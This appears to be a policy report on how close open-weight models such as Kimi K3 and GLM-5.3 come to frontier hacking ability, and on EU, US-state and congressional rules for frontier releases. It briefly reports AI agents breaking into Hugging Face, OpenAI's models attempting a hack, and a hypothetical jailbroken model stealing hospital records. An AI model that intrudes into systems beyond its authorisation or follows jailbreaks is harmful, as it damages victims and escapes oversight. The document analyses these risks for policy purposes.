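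Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own computers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires original vulnerability research on real targets.

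One possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits is that Moonshot trained it on answers from Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of doing this with Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of exploit writing. If that is right, safeguards on closed models also slow down developers who copy those models. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a developer could fill the gap with its own hacking data.

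### Do the tests underrate open models?

Some security researchers think government tests make open models look weaker than they are. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in ten private scenarios, including one based on a real account takeover at a large American bank. By contrast, AISI found that the newer GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 on short exercises and did worse on cyber ranges.

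Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the objection is plausible. Each model works best with particular prompts, tools and token budgets, and AISI says it did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. For example, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

Open models can also be overrated, because developers can tune them to do well on public benchmarks. Clark suspected this of Kimi K3, which seemed brittle given its high scores.

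For a government, underrating an open model is more dangerous than overrating it. Attackers can keep improving their tools for as long as they have the weights, and they can also train the model further. Moonshot AI soon showed that further training could improve Kimi K3 considerably. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model it launched in October is Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. Few attackers could afford training on that scale, but a government or another AI company could.

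### What the newer models can do

Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation.

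In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It says that NIST identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that an American developer, not named in the report's summary, found it comparable at building complete exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and finds a longer lag for the same model. Both results could be right, because a model can catch up on one skill sooner than on the average of several.

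Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But in December, AISI found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on Doing Life, the range with antivirus software that no model had completed in June. Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. In a harder version, where the model starts outside the network without a password, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Both failed all 12 attempts on Zero Energy. Kimi's successful runs cost about $42 each, and it never refused a task.

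These samples are too small to show which of the two models is better. AISI also did not test exploit development, where the missing hacking data might have mattered more. But on network attacks, Kimi was clearly not far from the June frontier even without that data.

AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Measuring from Mythos 5 makes the lag look short, because AISI's earlier tests had found that model about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Kimi on the new ranges, the lag was more than six months, closer to Barry's estimate.

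### The case for publishing weights

Open weights offer defenders privacy, customisation and a model they can study, and AISI's transparency team relies on them for some of its research. Defenders can also keep using an open model because nobody can switch it off, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access in June.

Open models also run without another company's classifiers, which often interrupt legitimate security work. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attempted hack by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder. Small organisations that can't get into a vetted programme can also use open models, if they can get the computing power.

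Ordinary businesses use open models mainly because they are cheap and easy to customise. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day for Airbnb. This version runs on servers in the United States. The House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

These are good reasons to publish most models, but they are weaker for a model that is the first of its kind to write reliable exploits. Defenders could get many of the same benefits from an older model, whose abilities attackers already have. Publishing a model also adds less risk as comparable models spread, so even a delay of a few months can prevent some harm.

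### What the lag means for head starts

Defenders with Mythos Preview had a head start of at most 211 days, from its announcement on 7 April to 4 November, Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In the earlier example, attackers need another week to write an exploit, so an owner who installs the fix within 218 days of defenders getting the model is never exposed. An owner who takes a year is exposed for 147 days.

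Even the first Project Glasswing partners probably had a shorter head start in practice, because GLM-5.3 may have given attackers similar exploit skills by the end of August.

The lag is also a poor guide to how dangerous open models are, because they keep improving even if the lag stays the same. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. In 2025 that might have been the difference between two fairly simple exercises, but now the best open and closed models can both break into a small company's network.

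### When a foreign developer publishes

Western governments can't make a Chinese company submit its model for review, but they often have a short time to test the model before the company releases the weights. Moonshot planned 11 days between Kimi K3's launch as a service and the release of its weights, and up to 12 days for K3.1 Pro. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 in seven days, which left enough time to warn defenders but not to fix much. AISI's results on K3.1 Pro came out more than a month after Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

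A government could also ask the developer to wait longer before publishing the weights. Z.ai and Moonshot have both taken some precautions, though neither Washington nor London forced them to. But publishing weights serves Chinese industrial policy as well as the companies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that open models let Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI cheaply, and that this use produces data for better models. Requests from Western governments are therefore more likely to delay publication by weeks than to stop it.

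The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee propose domestic measures, including tracking where Chinese models are used, sharing more information about threats and punishing companies that copy American models. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees compare these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes their warning that removal could again take years.

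These measures mostly address the risk of depending on Chinese models, or of hidden behaviour in them. A ban on federal use would do little to stop attackers, who can use the models whether or not their targets have adopted them. The committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

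The committees also want American developers to offer a competitive open-weight model. That could reduce dependence on China, but it would add to the hacking risk if the American model were more capable than those already available. A developer could avoid this by testing its model first and withholding the weights if it is better at hacking than the best open-weight model already published.

Stopping developers from copying closed models might slow the progress of open ones, if The Decoder is right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Governments could also require cloud companies to check who rents enough computing power to run a large model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, which would fill the memory of about ten high-end AI chips. Most criminals would have to rent that many. But GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open models,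 has only 320 billion parameters and would fit on two such chips, so the check would miss many people running it.

The House report says that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. This would give Western defenders more time to prepare for the next generation, but attackers could keep using GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

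## What the law requires: the European Union, US states and bills in Congress

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general legal requirement that developers get government approval before releasing a model. The binding rules instead require large developers to write plans for handling dangerous abilities, follow those plans and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, even though governments have become less enthusiastic about regulating AI in general.

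### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of knowing that it will.

Article 55 of the Act then gives the developer four duties. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown centre where Ji and Lohn work, the developer must test the model to identify systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties apply wherever the developer is based. They also apply to open-weight models, because the Act's exemptions for free and open models don't cover models with systemic risk.

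The four duties are very general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code that turns them into procedures. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The definition covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging, for example by automating vulnerability discovery and exploit writing. A signatory has to:

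1. Write a safety framework that divides the risk into tiers, based on measurable abilities, with at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. Test the model during development and before release.
3. Bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable.
4. Give the Commission's AI Office a report by launch day that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim one.
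5. Keep monitoring the model, and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

The Code also tells signatories to consider the software a model might be connected to and the computing power available when it runs. That should rule out tests in which a model fails only because its token budget ran out.

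But the company still sets the tiers, makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, and chooses the outside evaluators. Anthropic's decision to launch Fable 5.1 without letting AISI test it first would not break the Code if another qualified team had tested it before launch.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Act allows a fine if the company ignores the request. Refusing to hand over information is also enough for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines go up to €15 million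 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

These powers were not delayed, although the EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which has caused some confusion. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would move the deadline for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal does not change the powers over general-purpose models. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the models at issue in 2026 are too new to qualify for that extension.

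The AI Office does not appear to have announced any formal action over the hacking ability of a 2026 model. That fits the European Commission's stated approach, which treats technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice". The Commission planned to continue or intensify these dialogues after August. They may have led to changes in a safeguard, but they are private, so outsiders can't tell. Lawfare also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise these models by 2030.

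A dialogue is suitable when a company has tested too little, but it is much too slow for an emergency. The European Union has a legal power to recall a model and published grounds for using it, which the United States lacked in June, but the AI Office has not yet shown how fast it can act.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. California and New York place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*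 (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

Few cyberattacks would trigger the reporting deadlines. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, but not one that gives expert help to a human hacker. None of the attacks that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 would easily fit the definition, because people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

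Most kinds of incident are also reportable only if they cause actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes in its comparison of the state laws with a federal draft. In California, if spies copied the weights of a model like Mythos 5, the developer would have to report the theft only once it had led to death or injury. By then the report would be of little use to defenders. The European Code's five-day deadline applies to the theft itself.

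### Thresholds the developers wrote

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates the framework it has published. But the developer chooses the thresholds in that framework, and it can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The thresholds below for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta come from the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 comparison. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The consequences listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 policies.

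| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Writes working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
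| Anthropic | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | More testing, and consideration of tiered or phased access |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Tighter security for the weights, and a reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable before general release |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Breaks into a company-sized network protected by best practice, from start to finish, without human help | Restrictions that depend on the remaining risk |

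OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each apply their own rules honestly to the same test result and reach different answers. Suppose each had a model that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every run. OpenAI did have such a model, and rated it Critical. Meta could argue that the model didn't meet its threshold, because the threshold's example is a fully patched network and the computers in Zero Energy lacked recent updates. Anthropic would have to decide whether taking over a network is "destructive" if the model doesn't damage anything. Google DeepMind would need an estimate of expected harm, which no cyber range can provide.

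The Frontier Model Forum found that most of the frameworks focus on how a model could help unskilled attackers and generally don't discuss how it could help a well-resourced state hacking team.

A model can cross a threshold and still be released. GPT-6.2 Astra went on general release with a Critical rating, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy did not require it to. A law that enforces companies' own frameworks would have left both decisions to the companies.

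### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed to take some of that judgement away from developers. The first attempts came with limits on state law, which many states disliked. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, could have overridden the state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned its core into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. That version also barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

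By December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer included the override of state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals: the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published as an outline in November and later as a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

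| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | No approval or binding federal safety standards | Approval required for advanced models | Government tests; models must meet federal standards |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

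The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, but with a statute, companies would at least know who makes the licensing decisions.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government testers examine models before developers use them internally, not only before customers get them. These tests could catch problems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs defended the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

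Its main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act describes in the most detail how a power to block might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could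 cost $10 million a day.

The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on the same ground. If this had been law in June, the government could not have used export controls to stop Fable 5 on the ground of an imminent catastrophe. It would have had to give written reasons and, unless the danger was too urgent, let Anthropic respond. The government might still have claimed a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign intelligence services.

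The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would not necessarily have settled the argument over the Amazon jailbreak in Anthropic's favour. It excludes risks from information that is already public, but only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model. Anthropic's evidence that eight models could write the same exploit demonstration would not have met that test. This rule sensibly addresses the moving baseline, because otherwise each developer could defend a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals. But it would also let officials act against one company for something that several others already sell. The government would still have had to show a risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, and nothing public about the Amazon report suggests that it could have.

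None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act has been with House committees since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act has one formal Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### One release under each set of rules

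A hypothetical American company with a turnover of $20 billion trains a closed model using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With its safeguards off, the model can break into a defended network. The company wants to release it to everyone in Europe and the United States on 1 March 2027.

| Rules | Before 1 March | By launch on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notify the Commission during training, run cyber tests, bring in outside evaluators | Give the AI Office a report justifying the release |
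| California | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a report on the model's uses, limits and risks |
| New York | Publish a framework | Have incident reporting within 72 hours in place |
| Illinois | No audit until 2028 | No audit until 2028 |
| MONITOR Act, if in force | Get approval | Release only if approved |
| SAFE AI Act, if fully in force | Let government evaluators test the model, including before internal use | Release only if it meets federal standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it |
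| FRONTIER Act, July version, if fully in force | Publish a framework and have an independent organisation assess it | Publish a report on abilities and risks |

Under the laws that will be in force, the company can launch on schedule if it concludes that its safeguards are good enough. The AI Office could disagree and ask the company to withdraw the model, but it might not receive the company's report until launch day. The voluntary US review could let government testers examine the model earlier, if the company agreed. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January, only the emergency power would probably matter by March, because most of the Act's other provisions would take effect in July 2028.

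If the company reached the same ability with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the model would fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in California's law and the July FRONTIER Act but would still be covered in Europe. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that computing is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to risk, and suggests using it only as a first filter.

Suppose that on 10 March a customer jailbreaks the model and has it steal patient records from hospitals in France and Ohio. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $200 million. Under the European Code, the company would probably have to report the attack within five days of learning of its model's role. California would not require a report, because the damage is too small. New York's law has similar definitions, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would probably not apply either. Even if the damage reached $2 billion, California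 might not require a report, because a person directed the attack.

The result could be different if no customer had ordered the attack. If an agent working on an authorised test had entered the hospitals' systems without being told to, the SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable for what its model did to them. It is less clear whether the Act would also make the developer liable for a theft that a customer had requested.

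If the company published the weights instead, the rules that apply after launch would be mostly ineffective. The company could not see the attack on the hospitals, so it might never learn of an incident it had to report. The AI Office could make the company take down its files, but could not remove copies that others had made. The FRONTIER Act's July text partly reflects this problem by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Only a check before publication could keep such a model from attackers, and among these regimes only the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would require a model to pass a government check before release.
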